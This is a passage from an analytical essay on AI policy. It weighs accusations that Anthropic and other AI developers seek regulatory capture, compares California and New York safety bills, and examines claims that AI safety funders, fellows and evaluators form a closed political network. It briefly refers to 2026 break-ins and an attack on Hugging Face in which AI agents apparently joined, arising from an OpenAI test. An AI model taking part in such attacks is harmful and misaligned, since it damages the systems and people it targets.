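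He also widens the definition of a bootlegger, saying that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably one, including people at universities, think tanks and activist groups. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence. It led to a project in which researchers already at Stanford had studied AI and reported benefits as well as causes for concern.

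The wider definition of a bootlegger drops the useful part of Yandle's, which is that the bootlegger profits from the restriction itself. A safety researcher earns the same salary if the restriction fails, and might then raise more money from alarmed donors. If an income that depends on one's opinions is enough to make someone a bootlegger, Andreessen is one too, since his essay ends by promising that his firm will back as many AI builders as it can. Jacobs complains that Andreessen never examines this financial interest.

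Andreessen himself says it isn't enough to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and he accepts that the Baptists may be right even when bootleggers use them. He then argues that AI will not decide to kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals. The break-ins of July 2026 made that claim harder to rely on. He wants large companies and startups to be allowed to build AI as fast as they can, with no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He also wants governments to use AI to defend against criminals. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), his firm's introduction to a conversation about the essay, says he prefers to let the free market decide the future of AI.

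### From OpenAI's licence to Anthropic's shares

OpenAI later dropped the licensing proposal that had prompted the accusation, so critics needed a different company to accuse. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). If licensing had been a plan to shut out competitors, he gave up on it while OpenAI was still one of the leaders, though he may have concluded that a new Congress would never pass it.

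*Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) recounts that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark shared an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

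Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Anthropic's chief executive published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), in which he agreed with Vice President JD Vance on promoting the helpful uses of AI. Amodei also defended the company's support for SB 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder, he said that Congress had made little progress and that the law affected only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

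Sacks had made two claims, one about Anthropic's intentions and one about harm to startups. SB 53's revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim about startups, because most people wouldn't call a company with half a billion dollars in revenue a startup. But the threshold doesn't rule out harm to startups from other bills in the "frenzy", and it has no bearing on the claim about intentions.

At least one of Anthropic's defenders had a financial interest in the company. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and that his firm had invested in it. Sacks was an investor too, and he held public office.

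In August 2026, Sacks said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that he again called this regulatory capture. He claimed that Anthropic uses fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily comply with. The company disputed its critics' description of Amodei's position. After Amodei called for slower progress in September, critics could also connect the warnings with Anthropic's planned share sale.

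Warnings might raise the value of a company's shares in two ways. Investors may think that a product powerful enough to endanger the world must be worth a great deal. A company that wanted only this effect would talk about danger and resist any law that slowed it down. Warnings might also lead to rules that hold back competitors, and a company hoping for this would lobby for the rules. Anthropic has lobbied for rules, so hype cannot be the whole explanation.

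A limit on the pace of AI progress could help the leading company by making it harder to overtake. But it would also slow that company's growth, which is what buyers of its shares are paying for. The warnings have also harmed the industry. Another of Amodei's critics in Fortune's 2026 article complains that he is turning the public against AI, encouraging opposition to data centres and making business difficult for AI companies. Anthropic might still come out ahead if the public blamed its rivals more. The "MisAnthropic Statement" made roughly this accusation, and most of the safety groups behind it want stricter rules than Anthropic does.

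### What would prove capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry acquires from the state, which alone can compel people to obey. The industry offers votes and money in return, and it usually gets its way over the public because its members are few and each has a lot to gain, while each customer loses too little to make a fight worthwhile. Stigler wrote that an industry may seek subsidies, control over who can enter the market, power over substitutes and complementary products, and fixed prices. According to Yandle's retrospect, Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman added that no single group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance several demands, and so they serve the public interest at least in part.

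This theory makes capture easy to suspect. Nearly every rule benefits some company, so a benefit alone proves little. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), set a stricter test. Whoever alleges capture has to do three things:

1. Describe the public interest in the matter, in a way that others can challenge.
2. Show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
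3. Show that the industry intended the change and took action that could plausibly have caused it.

Carpenter and Moss are concerned with capture by the regulated industry. Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (*Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, 2023) also include capture by special interest groups. They warn that the most visible voices in industry and academia could steer AI policy towards views that most researchers in language technology may not share. Nolan reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, made a more hostile version of this complaint in October 2025, when he accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Under either definition, anyone who alleges capture has to show what the public interest was and how the policy departed from it.

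Describing the public interest is the hardest step for frontier AI, because the two sides disagree about how dangerous the models are. Testing a model before release serves the public if the model could help bring down computer networks, even when the test suits Anthropic, but the same test is a pointless barrier if the model couldn't. The charge of capture therefore can't settle the argument about risk, as it was meant to, because whether the charge holds depends on how dangerous the models are.

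Even so, some of a company's proposals look more self-serving than others. In July, Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models before release, whether open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities (Quartz, 2026). The exemption is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush startups, though it would not help a startup whose model was good enough to compete with Anthropic's.

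Amodei also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. He argued that distillation gives China a way around export controls on chips. A month earlier, Anthropic had told the Senate that the Chinese company Alibaba had attacked it in this way. The national security argument may be sound, but a crackdown would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitations of its product. Of the two requests, this one more closely matches an item on Stigler's list, the power over substitutes.

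### What the companies supported

State legislation allows a more direct check, because both the bills and the companies' positions on them are public. If the largest companies wanted regulation as a barrier against small ones, one would expect them to have supported bills that small companies could not afford to comply with. The table compares three bills that set safety duties for frontier developers.

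| Bill | Size threshold | Who would carry the duties | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train a model | Developers of the most expensive models | Anthropic gave cautious support after amendments. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. |
| California SB 53 (signed in 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the heavier duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | The largest developers | Anthropic backed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta did not. |
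| New York RAISE Act (signed in 2025, later amended) | $500 million in annual revenue, in the amended version | The largest developers | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signed law. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. |

The companies' positions on the bills do not fit Andreessen's prediction. Most of the big companies opposed the most demanding bill, SB 1047, although it exempted nearly all of their small competitors. Nolan notes that Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz, which says it speaks for startups, fought bills that would have placed no direct duties on most startups.

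The thresholds matter because much of the cost of regulation is fixed. Suppose that audits, reports and lawyers cost every developer $5 million a year. That would be 25% of revenue for a startup with $20 million in revenue, but 0.01% for a company with $50 billion. Andreessen meant this burden when he spoke of fleets of lawyers, and a revenue threshold removes it from the startup. The company most at risk is one that has just passed the threshold, which may also be the larger company's most promising challenger. With $500 million in revenue, it would spend 1% on the same duties, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company spends.

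A threshold can also catch more companies over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a rule based on a model's characteristics will eventually reach smaller firms that might not be able to comply. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million and the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the same run will cost about $17 million after five years. SB 1047 guarded against this by setting a minimum training cost as well as a minimum number of operations, and SB 53 does so by reserving its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, is more exposed to the problem.

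Ball would rather regulate companies than models. Under his proposal, developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models. He includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among the private bodies. But legal protection is valuable, so the companies would have a strong interest in deciding what they must do to earn it. Although the proposal is meant to avoid the faults of a central regulator, it needs the same scrutiny for capture by industry.

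Opponents of SB 1047 had a better argument about indirect effects. Many startups build on open-weight models that larger companies release for free. If the law made a developer responsible for what others did with a modified copy, the developer might stop releasing its models, and startups far below the threshold would lose them. That would do real harm, but the harm would come from the liability rules, not the expense of hiring lawyers. The liability rules also gave Meta, which had built its strategy on open models at the time, a commercial reason to oppose the bill.

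The changes made to SB 1047 before the vote are the best evidence about Anthropic's influence. In July 2024, the company offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Among other things, it wanted to drop a proposed new state agency and limit the state's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. The legislature made changes along these lines in August, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. But the changes made the bill less demanding for every developer it covered, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have asked for them if it had been trying to use regulation to keep out rivals.

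SB 53 offers more support for Sacks. It requires large developers to publish the kind of safety framework that Anthropic already had, so complying requires little new work from Anthropic. Yandle warns about companies that favour a standard because they already meet it. Any advantage Anthropic gains from the law, though, is over other large developers that have been less careful, not over startups. Whether that harms the public depends on whether the published frameworks make anyone safer. If they do, the public benefits when the law makes careless competitors catch up.

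### Capture by keeping rules away

Andreessen and Sacks look for capture in the rules that companies support. An industry can also capture policy by keeping rules weak or blocking them, which Carpenter calls corrosive capture.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, examines how this might happen. They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about which outcomes would count as capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence the topics that policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information. Seven described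 companies using their status to win over officials, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

Seventeen interviews cannot measure how much influence the companies have. The numbers only count how many experts raised each method, and an expert may raise a method because it is easy to see. Still, the answers weaken Andreessen's version of the charge, because the experts, who follow the policy process closely, were more worried about too little regulation than about a cartel. Agenda-setting fits both accounts, since a company that keeps legislators talking about extinction may distract them from the harms its products already cause or persuade them to license its competitors.

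Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge develop the idea of distraction in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025). They argue that companies use protective technologies to influence the law as well as to protect people. Some of these technologies help a company stay outside existing rules. For instance, it may train on synthetic data and argue that privacy law no longer applies. Safety practices such as publishing evaluations, developing alignment techniques and releasing open models instead encourage regulators to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. An official who sees an impressive testing programme may decide that no law is needed.

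The White House Accord of September 2026 fits this description well, since companies that might have faced a law made a voluntary promise instead. But the effect could exist without anyone having planned it. An evaluation may delay legislation and also find a dangerous fault. Yew and Judge would need two things to prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard: evidence of what the companies intended, such as internal documents, and proof that a better law would otherwise have passed.

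The record of the state bills gives their argument some support. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after most of the industry had campaigned against it. He said the bill singled out the largest models and might create a false sense of security, since smaller models could be dangerous too, so the campaign may not have been decisive. The Decoder reported that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure supporters of SB 53 while California was considering it. In New York, the governor's negotiated version of the RAISE Act reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from the legislature's $10 million to $1 million. Companies had wanted less regulation in all three cases, and the outcomes for SB 1047 and the RAISE Act favored them.

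Companies also have more opportunity to speak than their critics do. Goanta and colleagues report that of the 303 contributions to a 2021 public consultation on the European Union's AI Act, 28% came from businesses and 24% from business associations, compared with 17% from nongovernmental organisations and 6% from academic institutions. This majority gives companies many chances to set the terms of the discussion, though it doesn't give them control over the result.

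Opponents of regulation have Baptists and bootleggers of their own. Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, applied Yandle's theory to her experience in several administrations and to deregulation under the first Trump presidency. She found the pattern throughout, but the moral arguments that succeeded varied greatly with the administration. In the AI dispute, the Baptists can be people who sincerely believe in open science, free speech or victory over China, while the bootleggers can be investors and chip makers who would earn more without restrictions. By Andreessen's own reasoning, those profits are a reason to be as suspicious of the details of a deregulatory bill as of those of a licensing scheme.

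### Distrust that leads to stricter law

Fight for the Future, which has campaigned against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare, accepts much of what Andreessen says about executives but rejects his remedy. Its statement responding to the industry's calls for a pause in September 2026 describes the heads of AI companies as "self-interested billionaires" whose word nobody can trust. The group's director, Evan Greer, still believes them when they say the technology is dangerous.

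Greer can hold both opinions because she has other reasons for thinking AI dangerous. She cites harm that companies have already caused, the danger that people will use AI to kill each other, and swarms of agents. Most of her case doesn't depend on Amodei's essays. She also argues that distrust of executives is a reason to pass a binding law, since an industry that can't be trusted shouldn't regulate itself. Sacks and Andreessen would leave the same executives with fewer constraints and rely on competition to discipline them.

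Her demands are hard to combine, because she wants a strict law that neither entrenches the largest companies nor undermines open-source models. A size threshold like the one in SB 53 would protect small companies. Open models are harder to protect, because the developers most able to release a powerful one are large enough to fall under the law, and they can't withdraw it if a later test finds a fault. A legislature would have to decide whether such a developer must test the model before release, and how much responsibility it keeps afterwards. Those questions were among the most disputed in the debate over SB 1047, and lawmakers would have to answer them even if they ignored every AI executive.

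## The charge that safety experts are a closed circle with a political aim

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen people who advised on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics have since cited such connections to support a broader charge that the AI safety field's donors, researchers and evaluators form a closed circle and use safety to gain political control.

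### The fellows in Washington

Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised Politico's findings. Senator Chuck Schumer was leading an inquiry into how Congress should regulate AI, and each of his three main partners had a fellow paid by Open Philanthropy who worked on AI or a related issue. A fourth fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose committee had just unveiled plans for AI licensing. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such posts.

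The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Politico described as "effectively created" by Open Philanthropy. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* repeats that description but mentions only fellows in Democratic offices. Two of Schumer's three partners, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, were Republicans.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gives both sides of the argument that followed. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". Horizon replied that its fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it does not screen applicants for ideology. Both statements need qualifying. Open Philanthropy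 was not an AI company, although Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A fellowship that does not screen for ideology can still end up with like-minded fellows if mostly like-minded people apply.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that recommends Horizon to donors, claims that every fellow who has finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service. If so, the fellows weren't using Congress to get jobs at AI companies, but the programme's influence will outlast the fellowships.

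Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Semafor links the change to the organisation's irritation at critical coverage and its hiring of political communications staff, whereas Coefficient Giving (2025) said the new name suits an organisation that works with many donors. It did more to answer the conflict-of-interest charge in October 2026, when, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), it announced that by default it gives its shares in any AI company it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of their value. This removes a financial motive but does not address any ideological motive.

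Politico documented where the fellows worked, which is easier to establish than how they affected policy. Congress never passed the licensing plan. Critics in 2023 worried that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from immediate rules that "would tie the hands of tech firms". In 2026 The Dossier makes the opposite complaint, accusing much the same network of wanting too many rules. The list of fellows isn't enough to show which complaint is right, because it contains no evidence about the advice the fellows gave.

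### Where the money comes from

Coefficient provides most of the field's philanthropic money. Manifund, which also makes grants itself, updated its estimates on 1 November 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
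| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

These figures put Coefficient's share at about 72% in 2025 and 54% in 2026. They are rough, since some money passes from one funder to another and Manifund's numbers are often best guesses. The fall is partly due to the inclusion of the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI grants by November. Without it, the 2026 share would be 62%. The table leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on their own safety teams, so Coefficient's share of all safety spending is smaller.

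Coefficient Giving's own count is narrower, covering technical AI safety, security, and recruiting and training people for the field. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts that spending at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and Coefficient expects it to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator who proposes it, so very few people decide which safety organisations grow.

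The second donor critics usually name is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who created the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified 86% of the about $34 million that the fund recommended in 2025 as going to AI organisations. Tallinn is open about his political aims, and Manifund lists speed limits, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. In 2026 Moskovitz joined him in funding the main grant round. Tallinn provided $34.1 million and Moskovitz $29 million. The fund is therefore only partly an alternative to Moskovitz's money, since he provided almost half of that round.

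Both men invested early in Anthropic, and the company's staff may soon become large donors themselves, now that its shares trade publicly. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Coefficient expects new philanthropic money to reach the field but says it is unclear how much or when. The new donors could influence the field without giving anyone orders. If Anthropic shareholders give to groups whose work they admire, research that helps Anthropic build safer models will probably get more money than a campaign to shut the company down.

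AI companies also give money through their Frontier Model Forum, which supports the AI Safety Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research group, lists that fund among the group's backers, along with Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. FAR.AI therefore doesn't depend on a single funder, though several of its funders also support the same other groups. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from major AI companies, their employees and governments.

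Coefficient Giving agrees that the field needs more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) across all its causes. In an appeal to new funders, Coefficient Giving argues that they would create a more effective coalition, and it acknowledges that they could support groups that Good Ventures is not well placed to support. It estimates that the opportunities it recommends to them do two to five times as much good per dollar as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, though this estimate comes from an organisation asking for money.

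### How people move

Geoffrey Irving, who argued for a limited unilateral pause, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined Britain's AI Security Institute. He now leads Resolution, a new research organisation to which Coefficient has given $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found a nonprofit from which METR later emerged. In 2024 he became head of safety at the US government's AI institute. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

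Some of this movement is deliberate. Coefficient writes that many people, "especially among staff currently working at frontier AI companies", could achieve more by starting their own projects, and offers them money to do so. A reader could see this as nonprofits taking staff from industry or as industry gaining influence over nonprofits. Either way, future evaluators may be former colleagues of the people they evaluate. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces how research directions in the field began and spread, finds the work concentrated around a handful of organisations, with Anthropic the most connected.

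Other technical fields have the same difficulty, because the people who understand a complicated product have often helped to make it. The usual precautions are to disclose experts' interests and keep them away from decisions about former employers. These precautions work only if enough qualified people come from elsewhere.

### Inside the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed, now at the University of California, Los Angeles, and four colleagues began studying the AI safety field in 2022. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), they argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members took their ideas from effective altruism, the study of threats to human survival, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

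Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities:

- community-building through web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research
- prize competitions

They argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. She reads safety research on the same forums in her spare time, and eventually realises that the community that shaped her decisions is also influencing companies, universities and governments. They conclude that the community gains a lasting voice in debates about AI as its members spread through these institutions.

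In the Overthink interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes an AI safety community that was fairly small in 2022 but had a lot of money. She says its members posted research on forums without peer review, quickly built on one another's work, and created their own think tanks and polling organisations. She complains that well-known figures never have to say what the world would lose if they were wrong.

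The same interview contains evidence against the more conspiratorial versions of the charge. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. She also says the faction that wants to stop AI altogether is "not particularly well funded". That faction takes the danger most seriously, so its lack of funding is evidence against a single plan behind the spending.

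The study's team started with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried supported effective altruist causes until his exchange collapsed in 2022. A search that starts with that fund's grants will find many people with ties to effective altruism, whether or not they are typical of everyone who works on AI safety. The team also chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so the study can't show that this one is more closed than others. Researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on harms such as discrimination and surveillance, also write mostly with one another.

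The field has also become more technical since then. *A genealogy of AI safety* classed 67% of the developments it recorded for 2005–2013 as foundational and strategic work, but only 6% for 2024–2026. Technical work rose to about 60%. The speculative essays that Ahmed found on the forums are therefore less representative of the field now, although technical researchers can still share donors and assumptions.

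Ahmed and her colleagues never claimed to be testing whether AI is dangerous. Their study appeared in an issue of the journal First Monday on AI ideology and power. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that a small group of industrialists limits what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. Ahmed criticizes the field and, in the interview, calls some of its fears speculative. But she agrees with a friend who thinks that "things can get really weird really soon" and doesn't want to discard everything the community does.

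People inside the field share some of her worries. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual community outside universities avoided academia's problems but may have given up some of its strengths. Coefficient funds Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center, so in this case a funder has paid for criticism of the field it supports. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts, records a complaint that a conference meant to unite safety and ethics researchers still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

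*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) adopts Ahmed and colleagues' concern that a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation may become a monoculture. It proposes a code under which researchers would document their methods and publish their materials, so that outsiders could check and challenge their claims. The code would not change the friendships or funding within the community, but it would make them matter less.

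### "The Emerging AI Safety Blob"

On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*. It makes the charge that safety experts form a closed network more sharply political, claiming that people who once policed social media are now taking control of AI. The group's founder, Mike Benz, was a State Department official in Trump's first administration.

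The article's main human example is Aviv Ovadya, who served on the committee that reviewed applications to OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" programme in 2023. The programme offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help decide what rules AI systems should follow. In 2021 Ovadya had written to Facebook's Oversight Board about Donald Trump's suspended account, and the article says he "lobbied for censorship". By its own description, his submission set out alternatives to restoring or banning the account, such as a seven-day delay before each post or a comprehension test for readers. These are still heavy restrictions on a politician's speech, so the label is defensible, although some were milder than the ban already in force.

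The rest of the case against Ovadya depends on association. He had a fellowship at the German Marshall Fund, which hosted Hamilton 68, a dashboard that claimed to follow Russian influence on Twitter. The article connects him to the dashboard through that fellowship but describes no work he did on it. It also says the dashboard led to the censorship of Americans it had mislabelled as Russian bots. In the Twitter messages it cites, company staff objected that the dashboard's list of accounts included ordinary users. That supports the claim about mislabelling but weakens the one about censorship, because staff who distrusted the list were less likely to punish people for being on it.

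Ovadya also published an essay in the Journal of Democracy. The journal belongs to the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad. The endowment has published reports on how such groups can influence AI governance. But writing for the journal doesn't make Ovadya an agent of the endowment, and neither the essay nor the reports gave the endowment any power over an American AI company.

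The article treats Ovadya as one of many "regulatory migrants" who moved from fighting disinformation into AI safety. Ahmed, however, reports that the newcomers her team noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, along with some philosophy and physics. A few people certainly made the move that the article describes, especially into work on how chatbots should handle politics, but they are not representative of the people who test whether a model can break into a computer.

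The article calls METR Anthropic's favourite evaluator, says METR's chief executive has supported open borders, and notes that it works with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

METR works with Anthropic, but it has also tested OpenAI's models, and its report on the Hugging Face attack embarrassed OpenAI. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. That connection is more relevant than anyone's opinion about immigration, which has no bearing on how many agents joined an attack.

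The article's claims about RAND are accurate but incomplete. METR and RAND shared a grant from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund connected with the TED conferences, for work on testing AI for dangerous abilities. RAND has done research for the Pentagon since the 1940s and still earns most of its income from federal agencies. This federal funding gives elected officials leverage over RAND that they lack over a private foundation, though the article treats it as a warning sign. A critic of the network would have a stronger case by noting that Open Philanthropy has also funded RAND's work on AI, or that Jason Matheny, who became RAND's chief executive in 2022, once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

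Finally, the article describes a cycle in which companies commission evaluations, safety groups "produce and interpret alarming incidents", and donors pay journalists to report them. Evidence supports the last step. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell Center pays the salaries of reporters it places at Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian, NBC News and other newsrooms, with money from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed worries that some of these reporters bring the field's assumptions with them. She adds that about a fifth of TIME's recent lists of influential people in AI come from the safety field.

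The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile investigation, concedes that there is no public memo dictating stories to Tarbell's reporters. Donors can influence coverage without giving orders, because they decide which subject gets extra reporters. Newsrooms should tell readers when a donor pays for a story.

"Produce" is the least justified word in the article's description of the cycle. METR and Redwood Research interpreted the attack on Hugging Face, and a critic can dispute their interpretation, but the attack came from OpenAI's test.

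### Testing a model and policing opinions

The Dossier extends its comparison with social media in the essay first published by American Greatness. It quotes Shaunna Thomas, who heads an AI campaign group called the Guardrails Alliance and complained in a November 2025 essay that "oligarchs" had dismantled the trust and safety teams at social media companies. From this, The Dossier infers that AI safety groups want legal authority over dissidents. Thomas's essay is good evidence that at least one organiser in the AI debate misses the old moderation regime, but it doesn't show what METR or MIRI wants.

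The fear has a basis in real events. In March 2020 Twitter began removing posts that contradicted official guidance on the coronavirus, and Mark Zuckerberg later said that Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Meta to take down posts about the pandemic. Experts were sometimes wrong, and people could no longer say so on the largest platforms.

Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities differs from moderating content. An evaluator may give a model a copy of a computer network and see whether it can break in. The result does not depend on the user's politics, and other testers can repeat the exercise. A moderator who decides whether a post is misinformation has to judge what it says, and often has to choose a side in a dispute. It is therefore a mistake to treat a rule about testing for dangerous abilities as if it were a rule about moderation.

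Some AI policies do restrict speech, however. OpenAI's programme asked how its assistant should treat public figures and disputed viewpoints, and which content developers should refuse to produce. Ahmed describes how companies collect harmful requests, such as one for help with burning down a house to claim the insurance, and train a model to refuse them. With different examples, the same team could use this training to make a model refuse to defend an unpopular position on immigration.

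This danger also comes from the right. In July 2025 Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order covers only government purchases, but unlike a test of hacking ability, it gives officials a reason to judge a model's opinions.

Other cases fall in between, such as refusing to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious. This withholds information that biologists may have a good use for, but a rule against helping with such work is still far narrower than a rule against error. Readers can judge any proposal by whether a tester could apply it without knowing anyone's political views. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would pass if the company's safety commitments concerned break-ins and pathogens, but not if the company had also promised to suppress misinformation.

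The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* shows how easily the two kinds of rule can be confused. It reports that two employees of the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient, incorporated Humans First, a group that presents itself as a movement of everyday people. The group's website doesn't mention them. If the report is accurate, the complaint about disclosure is fair. But the article also calls the group "a censorship vehicle", arguing mainly that effective altruists use the word "safety" when they mean censorship. It adds that the resulting standards would come from institutions with no meaningful conservative representation. However, the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, sits on a panel that advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund on disputed grants but can't decide them.

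### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to pursue its own suspicion of a hidden network. Elon Musk, an early backer who had become a competitor, was suing the company over its plan to change from a nonprofit structure. OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company, partly to find out whether Musk was behind the criticism.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that had supported California's SB 53, wrote on X that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena. It covered private messages about SB 53 and OpenAI's restructuring, including messages to legislators and former OpenAI employees. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics while the bill was still under debate. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project,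 another watchdog group, said that OpenAI had asked for a record of every journalist and congressional office his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the dispute by filing a brief on Musk's side. He said OpenAI therefore wanted to know who was paying for Encode's involvement, and that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only made suggestions. But Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

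Kwon's explanation is reasonable for questions about Musk and the brief. A company facing a hostile lawsuit may ask whether its opponent is secretly paying witnesses and allies. The explanation is less convincing for requests for messages to legislators about a state bill, because those messages had little to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. A demand for the names of journalists is even harder to justify, since a small group that has to reveal its contacts may lose them.

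The subpoenas also suggest that not all safety groups are powerful insiders. A network with allies in Congress and a billionaire patron can still include organisations that have only a handful of staff and struggle to pay lawyers. The subpoenas came from OpenAI, which critics often place at the centre of the same network.

### What a shared funder can show

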